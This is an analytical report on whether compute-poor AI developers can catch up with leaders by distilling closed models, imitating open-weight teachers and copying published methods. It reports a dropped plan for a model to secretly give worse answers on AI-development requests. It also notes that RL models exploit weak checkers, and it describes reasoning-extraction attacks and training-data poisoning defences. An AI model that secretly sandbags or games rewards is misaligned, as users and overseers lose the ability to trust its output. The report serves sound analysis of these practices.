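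RL gives one score to an attempt that may be thousands of tokens long, and that score doesn't identify which tokens caused a failure. In on-policy distillation, a teacher model scores every token the student writes. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, gives the example of a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. A small student model treated it as arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher penalised the tokens that began the mistaken reasoning but hardly penalised the wrong answer, which followed from the earlier text.

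On-policy distillation can save a lot of compute. Alibaba's Qwen team started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a teacher's answers and scored 55.0 on AIME. The team reported that ordinary RL raised the score to 67.6 in 17,920 chip-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 in 1,800. In its own replication, Thinking Machines Lab took a student from 60 to 70 per cent on AIME in about 150 updates. It calculates that this took about a ninth of the FLOP needed to reach the same score by imitating more of the teacher's answers, or a thirtieth if those answers also had to be generated. These savings are less certain than Alibaba's because Thinking Machines Lab never trained the model it used for comparison. It extrapolated from smaller datasets that ordinary imitation would need about 2 million prompts.

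By 2026, followers no longer had to write the software themselves. In July, the research organisation LMSYS added on-policy distillation to its open RL framework, for use either alone or with ordinary rewards. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) reports a test in which one machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips was enough to teach a 35-billion-parameter model to reason more briefly without losing accuracy. This was a modest change of style, so it provides little evidence about harder skills. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a summary of later research, reports that scoring each token separately is surprisingly brittle on long tasks, where the method should help most.

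A more basic obstacle for outsiders is that on-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote, which APIs do not normally provide. A follower can save compute by using the method with an open-weight teacher, such as a Qwen or GLM model. But only Anthropic can use Claude this way, and only OpenAI can use GPT. The compute-rich developers therefore have the best teachers for the most efficient method, so the asymmetry test favours them.

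A follower could approximate the method with text alone by sending its student's half-finished attempt to a closed model and training on the model's continuation, much as in DAgger. Each example would cost more because the request would include the whole attempt so far. The student would also see only one continuation at each point.

### Agents trained on a stronger model's work

Experiments in 2026 suggest that plain imitation still works fairly well on agentic tasks, at least for small models. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents without RL by having Qwen 3-32B imitate open-weight GLM models from Zhipu. Their group at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, had 32 chips and three researchers.

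To make each pair of examples, the researchers pointed the teacher at a random function in a codebase and told it vaguely that a certain kind of problem was nearby. The teacher made some change and wrote a description of it as if proposing it to the project's maintainers. In a second attempt, the teacher saw only that description and tried to reproduce the change. The researchers measured how many lines of the original change reappeared, so they did not need working tests for every codebase. They produced more than 200,000 recorded attempts this way.

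The table shows scores on SWE-bench Verified with each model's context limited to 32,000 tokens. All the models except GLM-4.6 are Qwen 3-32B or agents built on it.

| Model | Training for coding tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | None beyond Alibaba's own | 24.4 |
| SkyRL-Agent | RL alone | 39.4 |
| DeepSWE | RL alone | 42.2 |
| SERA, smaller teacher (GLM-4.5-Air) | Imitation alone | 46.6 |
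| SERA, larger teacher (GLM-4.6) | Imitation alone | 49.5 |
| GLM-4.6 | The teacher itself | 60.8 |

Shen and colleagues estimate that it costs $2,000 to beat the earlier fully open agents and $9,000 to match Devstral-Small-2, a strong open-weight coding model of similar size. They also calculate that their method matches an RL-trained agent's score at one twenty-sixth of the cost. The savings are largely in data and infrastructure, and they depend on Zhipu having trained and released the teacher model.

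FrogBoss and SERA are both built on Qwen 3-32B, but FrogBoss learned from Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and SERA from an open-weight model. With a 64,000-token context window, FrogBoss scored 54.6 and SERA scored 54.2. The two groups made their data in different ways, so this isn't a clean comparison of teachers, but it suggests that a developer of small coding agents loses little performance by using an open-weight teacher.

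SERA falls behind on tasks that need longer contexts. With a 64,000-token context, Devstral-Small-2 scored 59.1, about five points ahead of SERA, and with 256,000 tokens it scored 68.0. Shen and colleagues trained SERA only on attempts of up to 32,000 tokens, and they say the lack of RL also puts it at a disadvantage at longer contexts. They found that attempts whose changes did not match the original at all were as useful for training as exact matches, at least up to 7,400 examples. An unsuccessful attempt can still show a student how to find its way around a codebase. Being able to train on such attempts makes data cheaper to produce, but it also suggests that small students are mostly learning general working habits, and progress from those may run out.

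Shen and colleagues could match the teacher model only in narrow cases. A student trained on 8,000 attempts at changing Django, a widely used web framework, solved 52.2 per cent of the benchmark's Django tasks, against 51.2 per cent for its teacher, GLM-4.5-Air. Making the data and training the student cost $1,300. They accept that, in general, the teacher largely limits how well the student can perform, and that reinforcement learning may be the only way forward at the frontier, where no stronger teacher exists.

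Raoof and colleagues aimed for broader ability. They ran more than 100 experiments on how to make training data, then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 100,000 task attempts by GLM-4.7. The fine-tuned model scored 54.0 on SWE-bench Verified. It averaged 44.8 over seven agentic benchmarks, including medical, financial and general office tasks, up from 22.8 before fine-tuning. Two versions of Qwen3-32B that other teams had trained with RL averaged about 27, but those teams used only 4,500 tasks each, so the comparison favors imitation.

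The strongest teacher was again a poor choice among the five that Raoof and colleagues compared. GPT-5.3-Codex, a closed OpenAI model, scored best on the benchmarks, but its student scored worst on all three tests. On the SWE-bench subset, its student scored 21.7, compared with 28.0 for a student of GLM-4.7 and 33.3 for a student of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. One possible reason is that OpenAI's customers see what its model does but not its full reasoning. Anthropic says that Moonshot and MiniMax extracted mainly agentic coding and tool use from Claude, but these results give some reason to doubt that a closed model's agentic work helps a student much more than a good open-weight model's.

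RL still improved performance after imitation. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 10,000 examples, then with RL on 5,000 tasks, averaged 27.9 on the seven benchmarks, about the same as one trained on 100,000 examples without RL (27.4). The main RL run took 24 Nvidia A100 chips 46 hours, or about 1,100 chip-hours. The model trained on more examples still scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, 38.9 to 31.9. Raoof and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the RL experiments with the 32B model, so these results may not hold for a larger model.

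Before RL, the agent tended to loop between thinking and searching through files. Afterwards, it looked around briefly, made its change and submitted it. A model learns to work this efficiently from its own wasted steps.

### What a follower still has to build

Even with excellent examples, a follower that wants to train its own agents needs environments, which are tasks in a setting where the model can act and fail safely. A typical environment is a sealed container holding a copy of a software project with a known bug and the tests that the fix has to pass. Developers need many environments, and the choice affects how well the agent performs. In the 8B experiments, Raoof and colleagues ran the same RL procedure on eight sources of tasks, and the resulting agents scored between 21.0 and 35.7 on the SWE-bench subset. The best source consisted of short programming-contest problems, each solved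 by a single function, with no codebase to navigate. These problems were all easy to run in the same setup and hard enough for the model to learn from, but not so hard that it kept failing.

The environments also need reliable checkers. DeepSeek collected about 7,700 problems from two programming-contest websites that keep their test cases private, so it had an earlier model write test generators. It threw out tests that correct solutions failed, then kept those that caught mistakes in wrong solutions. A model in RL will find flaws in a weak checker, as R1 did with its reward models. DeepSeek still considers applying RL at scale to tasks such as writing, which no rule can grade, an open problem.

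A follower can use outside models to write both tasks and tests. Its own model then learns by attempting the tasks, so the limits on imitating another model's text don't apply. This may be one of the more valuable uses of access to a strong model, and it takes far fewer tokens than collecting complete worked attempts.

The last requirement is the software and hardware to run everything together. DeepSeek's system moves models on and off the chips between stages and runs the slow checks in the background while the model writes its next attempts. Shen and colleagues chose imitation largely because they lacked the staff for such a system, and noted that recent papers on RL for coding agents list many more authors than theirs. That obstacle matters more to universities than to the companies accused of distillation. Lambert judges from Chinese developers' published research that they have excellent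 RL infrastructure despite their shortage of chips. Epoch AI thinks developers with little compute will probably still have to build their own environments and do their own RL training.

Agentic tasks also need more compute for each attempt. DeepSeek did relatively little RL on software engineering because running the tests took so long, and its models improved less there than in math. R1 beat V3 by 49.2 to 42.0 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 79.8 to 39.2 on AIME. If each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts had taken ten times as long, which is plausible for work on a large codebase, the run would have used about a million chip-hours, more than a third of what V3's pretraining took. A follower could shorten that run with demonstrations, a well-chosen set of tasks or an open-weight teacher, but it would still need its own compute for the rest.

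## What the owner of a leading model can withhold

A distiller can train only on what the teacher model's owner lets customers see. The owner can hide the model's reasoning, withhold the model, refuse some requests and close accounts that behave like a competitor's. Each measure makes the product worse, or harder to buy, for ordinary customers. All have proved imperfect. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* that there was no immediate "silver bullet".

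### Hiding the reasoning

Google's Gemini models at first showed their reasoning traces, which let the Stanford-led group use them to train s1. Google soon hid the traces, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects. Customers of the leading closed models now usually see at most a summary of the reasoning.

OpenAI tried to measure how much a model's owner withholds by hiding the model's exact traces. *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes the study, in which the company trained copies of one pretrained student on a teacher's work in programming and defensive security. One copy learned from the teacher's exact traces, and the other from what customers normally see, which is the final answers, the summaries and the record of tool use. After supervised fine-tuning, the student with the exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks. After some additional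 RL, it kept its advantage only when the students could use more compute on each answer, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. With less compute, the student trained on summaries did better, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

OpenAI takes this as evidence that protecting the traces can limit the transfer of dangerous skills. But the result also suggests that hiding traces hurts a follower that can do its own RL less than one that relies on imitation. The study covers one domain, and OpenAI has an interest in the result.

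Owners also have to stop a model from revealing its hidden reasoning on request. In OpenAI's automated tests, attempts to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic estimates in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new measures cut the amount of data distillers harvested by 90 to 99 per cent.

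The difference between a 90 and a 99 per cent cut matters. Lambert put the alleged extraction by Moonshot and MiniMax at 150 to 400 billion tokens. If the cut applied to all of that, 90 per cent would leave 15 to 40 billion tokens, around the size of Olmo 3's whole fine-tuning set, and 99 per cent would leave 1.5 to 4 billion, a little less than DeepSeek used for R1. The comparison is rough because Anthropic counts only reasoning tokens. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* adds that the figure comes from Anthropic's own platform and doesn't measure whether distillers went to other suppliers.

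Hiding reasoning traces also hurts paying customers. O'Shei, a software developer, complains in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) that users pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them. The first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions often appears in its trace, so without the trace a faulty run goes on longer before anyone notices.

Filters that look for extraction attempts also catch legitimate requests. Anthropic claims a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent. If one request in 10,000 were a real attempt and the filter caught every one, a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean blocking about ten legitimate requests for each real attempt. Since 24 September 2026 Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, to make repeated attempts expensive, so some legitimate customers may pay for answers they never get. Clubic's *Anthropic pense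 avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that several developers had to rewrite software that relied on Claude's earlier handling of traces, and that Anthropic does not know how long the new defences will last.

### Holding back models and refusing requests

An unreleased model's outputs are not available for outsiders to train on. Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to offer Claude Mythos to the general public because it was so good at hacking, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. In September, OpenAI restricted the strongest cybersecurity functions of GPT-6 Astra. Its stated reason in *Path to Astra* (2026) was safety rather than preventing distillation. The company said that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without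 a person guiding each step.

Whatever the motive, a restricted release favours the owner under the asymmetry test, because the owner can still use the model to train its own smaller ones. Interconnects says that leading developers keep some models entirely internal for this purpose. But the owner loses sales while rivals may be selling something nearly as good.

A developer can instead sell the model and refuse some requests. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, which has Mythos's hacking skills behind strict filters. Just after its release, a journalist at Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and the filters passed the question to a weaker model. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards may also mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow or stop long-running tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber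 tools* (2026).

To protect knowledge of how to build AI, Anthropic also planned for Fable 5 to give subtly worse answers to requests aimed at developing frontier language models, without telling the user. Neither competitors nor academics testing the model could have known which answers to trust. Lambert called the plan "appalling", and many other researchers objected. Anthropic dropped it the next day and announced that Fable 5 would openly pass such requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

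Refusing harmful requests also withholds less than it seems to. OpenAI points out that a model trained on many harmless coding answers may learn skills that transfer to attacks on software. To keep all of those skills from a student model, a developer would have to refuse ordinary programming work, which is much of what its customers pay for.

### Checking accounts and detecting bulk use

Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists its other controls, including stricter checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, and the sharing of technical evidence with other developers and cloud companies. Anthropic also trained classifiers to recognise requests used for distillation.

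A single request rarely reveals distillation. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking for the careful reasoning of an expert data analyst, which any business might send. The company becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Detection therefore works better against large campaigns than small ones. A developer that wants a billion tokens of coding work has to send many similar requests, but s1 needed only 1,000 worked examples.

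Stricter checks are hardest on students, researchers and small companies, the customers with the least time for paperwork. The direct loss of revenue seems modest. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. At Opus 4.6 list prices, a trillion tokens would bring in between $5 million and $25 million, depending on how much of the traffic was output. Even the revenue from several trillion tokens would be small compared with the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in one quarter.

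### Spoiling the text as training data

*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), by Savani, Trockman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, proposes a way to show customers a trace that a competitor can't usefully learn from. When the teacher model has several reasonable ways to continue a sentence, the method favours those that would most harm a student trained on them.

The owner doesn't know what student a distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a proxy. In principle it could take each candidate word, train the proxy on it and check whether the proxy got worse at, say, math. Doing that for every word in the vocabulary at every position would be hopelessly expensive. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. The owner calculates once which small change in the proxy's parameters would make it worse at math, and keeps a second copy with that change applied. For each candidate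 word k, the harm is then approximately

harm(k) = [ln p(k | worsened proxy) − ln p(k | original proxy)] ÷ ε

where ε is the size of the change. If the worsened copy gives a word more probability than the original does, then learning that word moves a student in the harmful direction. The teacher chooses its next word with probability proportional to

exp(ln p(k | teacher) ÷ T + λ × harm(k))

where T is the sampling temperature and λ sets the strength of the poisoning.

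In the following invented example, T is 1 and the teacher has three candidates for its next word. The third column gives λ × harm(k).

| Word | Teacher's probability | Adjustment | New probability | New probability with λ five times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| therefore | 0.3999 | +1 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| fiber | 0.0001 | +2 | 0.0004 | 0.035 |

The teacher only writes "therefore" more often at the lower setting, which no reader would notice, but at the higher setting it writes "fiber" about once in every 28 choices, which is enough to ruin a paragraph.

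Savani and colleagues used DeepSeek's 7B distilled model as the teacher, a 3B Qwen model as the proxy and a 3B Llama model as the student, and tested them on two sets of math problems. With their method, the teacher could still answer 70 per cent of the problems correctly while producing traces that left the student worse than if it had never trained on them. Raising the temperature, which makes the teacher's choices more random, had the same effect on the student only after the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20 per cent. The method worked even though the student came from a different model family than the proxy.

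The published samples suggest what customers would have to tolerate. When the teacher scored 82 per cent, its trace read almost normally. At 71 per cent, one trace began by repeating the word "fiber" and refusing to do sales calculations before the model solved the problem. At 28 per cent, most of the text was nonsense. The strength that reliably harms the student is close to the strength at which the text becomes unfit to sell.

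The owner also needs extra computation, because generating each token takes two passes through the proxy. With a 3B proxy and a 7B teacher, this adds about 86 per cent to the arithmetic per token. The same proxy would add only about 16 per cent for a model with V3's 37 billion active parameters, though a student of that size might need a larger proxy.

Later work tries to reduce these drawbacks. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only the few parts of a trace that matter most to a student, so that the rest stays coherent and the change is harder to notice. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) criticises having to run a proxy during generation and aims to keep the reasoning fluent. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrites the trace after the teacher has finished it. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice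 test of general knowledge, the rewriting reduced students' accuracy to about 10 per cent, the level of random guessing. Swapping 30 individual tokens in each trace had much less effect.

The protection may not last through a follower's whole training process. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that such defences fail easily once the student model is trained further with RL. That agrees with OpenAI's finding that exact traces gave less of an advantage after RL. The companies accused of distilling all do their own RL, so their models are probably better able to recover from spoiled data than the small student models in most of these experiments.

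### Kimi K3 as a natural experiment

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, is a rough test of what a model's owner can withhold through refusals. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that a White House adviser claims Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's best outputs, and that Moonshot denied in July that K3 came from distillation. If the adviser is right, K3 should be weaker on requests that Claude refuses than on those it answers freely.

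Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3's ability to attack computer systems. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares K3 with GLM-5.2, Zhipu's open-weight model, and with the most cyber-capable American models. The first test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. A full exploit lets the attacker run any code on the target. The second test simulates an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

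| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Full exploits out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure everything those models could do, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers call the results preliminary. K3's overall cyber rating rests on ExploitBench alone, and the simulated network had no defenders.

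The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 lags in hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive requests, so a dataset made from Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming and general knowledge but few exploits. K3 could match American models on ordinary benchmarks without learning to hack as well as they do. Switching off the safeguards revealed abilities that a distiller could hardly have reached through the public product.

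The explanation is plausible, but the tests support it only weakly, because K3 could have scored badly for other reasons. Moonshot may have done less RL on such tasks, which need their own environments and checkers. K3 made no full exploits, so its 32 per cent must have come from the earlier stages, as one would expect of a model that had learned the relevant programming but had little practice at finishing an attack.

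Moonshot may also have had other priorities. Anthropic's account of what Moonshot sought from Claude lists coding, data analysis, tool use, computer use and vision, but not hacking. Or K3 may have been developed with less compute than the American models, in which case it should trail them on other hard tasks too.

Comparing K3's gap across subjects would help to decide between these explanations. In November 2025, CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on cybersecurity, software engineering, science and math. If K3 were equally far behind on long, difficult tasks that no filter blocks, compute or a general shortage of RL would be the likelier cause. If it trailed only in cybersecurity, that would suggest refusals or Moonshot's priorities.

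Tests within cybersecurity could narrow down the cause further. Claude helps with a good deal of defensive work, such as finding and repairing flaws. If Claude's refusals were responsible, K3 should perform much worse on tasks that Claude refuses than on equally long tasks that Claude helps with. If a shortage of RL were responsible, K3 should also do poorly on long defensive tasks. Outsiders would probably need Moonshot's training records to distinguish the effect of refusals from that of Moonshot's priorities.

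By October, CAISI had rated Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet and able to build complete exploits, according to The Tribune's summary of Anthropic's claims. Anthropic says that Zhipu extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models. Zhipu did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If Anthropic is right, the American models' refusals did not prevent the extraction. If Zhipu developed the capabilities independently, a company with a small fraction of Anthropic's compute could build them without distillation. Either way, the weakness K3 showed in July did not hold Chinese developers back for long, though American models had also improved. OpenAI claimed in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench.

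### Buying other people's conversations

A distiller can train on a model's answers to other people's questions. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), an article on the national security site Lawfare, describes a grey market that gives people in China access to American models. Its customers include professors, students and programmers as well as AI companies. Some resellers record their customers' requests and the models' responses, and sell them to Chinese developers as training data. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) also reports that foreign developers have bought records of conversations held through legitimate accounts, which makes the practice hard to halt entirely.

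Such records are probably less useful than answers a distiller requests itself. They leave out the hidden reasoning, and they cover whatever the customers happened to need. Guha and colleagues found that the choice of programming questions alone could change a student's score by 17 points. But records of real programming sessions show a model using tools and responding to errors in an actual project, which is hard to invent. Neither article indicates how many tokens change hands.

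Uren expects the market to adjust to any restriction short of an outright ban. He thinks the American export controls on Mythos and Fable, which the government lifted at the end of June 2026, probably would have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because they effectively stopped everyone from using the models. He sees more promise in penalties for particular companies, but doubts that Washington would risk its wider relations with China to impose them.

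The owners could stop selling API access and offer their best models only inside their own products, though someone could still record the text those products show to customers. Lambert wrote in Interconnects in February 2026 that some companies may stop selling access if they come to see distillation as an extreme risk, but he thinks an API is too basic a product for any leading laboratory to give up soon. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have both kept particular models or abilities from the general public, but they still sell API access to other models.

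## Reproducing methods that others have proved

Closing accounts and hiding reasoning traces can slow distillation, but they do little to stop a competitor from working out how the owner built its model.

### How methods spread

A paper can save a follower many experiments. DeepSeek, for instance, published its version of a technique called sparse attention. A language model normally compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of them, which saves computation and memory on long texts. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that other Chinese developers, including Zhipu, had adopted DeepSeek's version. They still had to make it work in their own models, but they already knew it worked in a large one.

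An open-weight release adds details that a paper may leave out. The files show exactly how the network is laid out, and anyone can run the model to check the developer's claims about it.

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, including things that are rarely published, such as which promising ideas failed. Epoch AI mentions moves from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral AI. It also points out that people move the other way, especially from universities to the richest companies, and that most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Staff movement therefore probably helps the leaders at least as much as the followers.

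Knowing only that something works saves a follower less than having the published method. Suppose a developer has ten plausible ways to get a result, only one of which works, and each costs $1 million to test at scale. Testing them in random order takes 5.5 tests on average, or $5.5 million. A follower that knows which one worked needs one test, and a follower with a hint that narrows the options to two needs 1.5 on average. A follower that knows only that one of the ten works still needs 5.5 on average, but it runs far less risk of spending the money and finding nothing. Epoch AI compares the effect of knowing that a result is possible to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after the first one did.

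Epoch AI cites an economic study of how much companies gain from one another's research. It found that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 per cent. Market value isn't compute, but an effect of that size doesn't suggest that a company can overcome a tenfold disadvantage in compute by copying others.

### RoseTTAFold and AlphaFold 2

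Protein structure prediction is an unusually clear case of a follower working from limited information. Biologists want to use a protein's sequence of amino acids to predict the shape it folds into. In late 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did this far better than any rival at CASP14, an international contest. Within about seven months, a small academic team led from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington had built RoseTTAFold, which came fairly close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

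According to Epoch AI, the RoseTTAFold team knew only the outline of DeepMind's design for AlphaFold 2. They knew that a single network turned the aligned sequences of related proteins into a structure, and that it used attention, as language models do. They also knew that its final part was built so that rotating the protein would rotate the prediction in the same way. The team did not know the specific architecture, loss functions or training techniques. DeepMind published these details on 15 July 2021, the day the RoseTTAFold paper appeared.

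On the CASP14 proteins, RoseTTAFold had an average TM-score of 80.3 per cent and AlphaFold 2 had 90.2 per cent, according to figures Epoch AI read off a published chart. The TM-score measures how closely a predicted shape matches the real one. RoseTTAFold fell short of a perfect score by about twice as much as AlphaFold 2 did. DeepMind's outline was enough to reach most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and the details DeepMind had not published probably accounted for much of the remaining gap.

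It is harder to say whether the follower saved compute. RoseTTAFold trained for four weeks on 64 Nvidia V100 chips. Assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 30 per cent utilisation, Epoch AI estimates that this took 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about half its estimate of 3 × 10^21 for AlphaFold 2. This implies a peak speed of about 30 trillion operations per second for each chip, but Nvidia quotes up to 125 trillion for the V100's specialised matrix units. At 30 per cent of that higher speed, RoseTTAFold would have used 5.8 × 10^21 FLOP, nearly twice as much as AlphaFold 2. The real utilisation of those units was probably much lower, but the comparison is too rough to show which model used less compute. Epoch AI guesses that AlphaFold 2 made better use of its compute overall.

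Baker's laboratory had also worked on protein structure since the 1990s. A team without that experience would probably have learned much less from the same outline.

### The race to reproduce o1

When OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, it said it had used RL to train the model to write a long chain of reasoning before answering. It also said accuracy kept improving with more RL and more time to reason. The announcement included several sample traces of this reasoning, but customers saw only summaries. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training tasks, the scoring rules or the size of the model.

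| Date | Release | Weeks after o1's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI's o1-preview | 0 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek's preview of R1 | 10 |
| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI's full o1 | 12 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 | 19 |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 |

OpenAI's most useful disclosure was probably that more RL kept helping, because other developers then knew where to put their effort, though not how to do the RL. Many outsiders suspected an elaborate method, such as searching a branching tree of possible next steps or training a separate model to grade each step of the reasoning. DeepSeek tried both, and *DeepSeek-R1* describes them as unsuccessful attempts. Moonshot reported that k1.5 did not need them either. Any developer that started after January 2025 could skip those experiments or at least put them off.

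DeepSeek published R1's parameters along with its reward rules and training stages. Moonshot described how it trained k1.5, including a penalty for needlessly long reasoning, but did not release the parameters. Both companies reported contest math scores similar to o1's.

DeepSeek had already done relevant work by September 2024. It had published GRPO that February, and it had a strong base model, V3, by the end of the year. This preparation helped it catch up in four months, and a company that had to build these things first would have taken longer. It is disputed whether DeepSeek also used OpenAI's outputs.

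The dates may also understate the real delay, because OpenAI had probably finished most of the work on o1 some time before announcing it. Epoch AI has heard secondhand that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after the announcement, though Anthropic's first public reasoning model came out five months later. If this is true, a compute-rich company copied o1 faster than DeepSeek did but took longer to release the result.

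Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total. Its figure for o1 is ten times as much, 4 × 10^25, but it calls this a speculative guess, which assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the later training. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o is 10^25 to 5 × 10^25, so on the same assumptions the ratio could be anywhere from 2.5 to 12.5. There is no comparable estimate for k1.5.

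Most of R1's apparent saving comes from V3's cheap pretraining, which DeepSeek would have had even if o1 had never existed. DeepSeek gained confidence from OpenAI that long reasoning trained with RL would work.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes an estimate that early reasoning models gave roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on benchmarks like GPQA and MATH. OpenAI had that advantage to itself for a few months. Once its competitors had it too, the gain largely cancelled out under the asymmetry test, and the companies with more chips could do more RL.

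### Building on someone else's base model

A follower can take an open-weight model's parameters and train them further, as the Berkeley and Stanford groups did. It can also copy the model's design and pretrain its own parameters, which avoids much of the research but still requires a full training run.

*The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, an AI Proem newsletter article based on conversations in Beijing in early 2026, reports that many Chinese developers treat DeepSeek's open models as a shared foundation. Someone at a leading laboratory told the writer that Moonshot had built Kimi K2.5 on DeepSeek V3, and that Zhipu had built GLM-5 on V3.2. Another person described a belief inside their company that months of experiments could produce a worse result than waiting for DeepSeek's next release. The writer presents these claims as unverified.

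If they are right, a developer can spend its limited compute on post-training and leave most pretraining research to DeepSeek. The same sources described a similar delay in the market for training data. An American laboratory might pay about $10 million for a set of expert-labelled examples that the supplier agrees not to resell for one or two months. Chinese developers can then allegedly buy part of the set for $1 million to $2 million. Some reportedly first distil a model trained on the full set, then buy a smaller amount of the original data to fill in what distillation missed. On this account, Chinese developers are "a few months behind" partly because they wait for the exclusive period to end and then run the training.

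Other evidence in the article suggests that Moonshot and Zhipu do much more than fine-tune DeepSeek's parameters. According to Nvidia's description of Kimi K2.5, Moonshot continued pretraining its K2 base model on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly the amount DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. K2 also has about a trillion parameters, compared with V3's 671 billion, so Moonshot cannot have just continued training V3. The evidence fits better with Moonshot copying parts of V3's design. Zhipu built its own software to speed up RL. One reader asked why, if other Chinese developers just wait for DeepSeek, the GLM and Kimi models consistently score higher than DeepSeek's on benchmarks.

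Shared base models make followers dependent on whoever releases them. If DeepSeek published late or stopped publishing, a company that had cut back its own pretraining research would have to rebuild that research or find another source of base models. A company that had copied only the design would be much less exposed, because it would already know how to do a large training run.

### What copying does not save

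A follower that learned a leader's complete recipe on the day of release would still have to train a model with it. Epoch AI gives three months as an example of how long that takes. V3's final pretraining run took 55 days, so the example is reasonable for a developer with a few thousand chips. Usually the follower doesn't have the complete recipe and first has to find the missing parts by experiment.

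The accounts of MiniMax and Zhipu suggest that reproducing proven methods still takes a lot of compute. If copying let companies skip most experiments, we would expect followers to put a larger share of their research compute into final runs than leaders do. The table gives Denain and Wu's figures for these shares in dollars.

| Company | Research and development compute | Final runs | Everything else | Everything else for each dollar of final runs |
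|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | $4.5 billion | $9.40 |
| Zhipu | $216 million | $27 million | $189 million | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | $32 million | $109 million | $3.40 |

MiniMax fits the prediction, but Zhipu barely does. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the matter, and "everything else" includes more than experiments. A follower might also use what it saves by copying to develop new ideas of its own, and its ratio would then resemble a leader's even if copying had helped a lot.

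In absolute terms, OpenAI's "everything else" was about 24 times Zhipu's and 41 times MiniMax's. It isn't clear how much of that difference comes from copying and how much from being unable to afford more. The two are connected, because a company that can't afford to test its own ideas has to rely on methods that others have tested.

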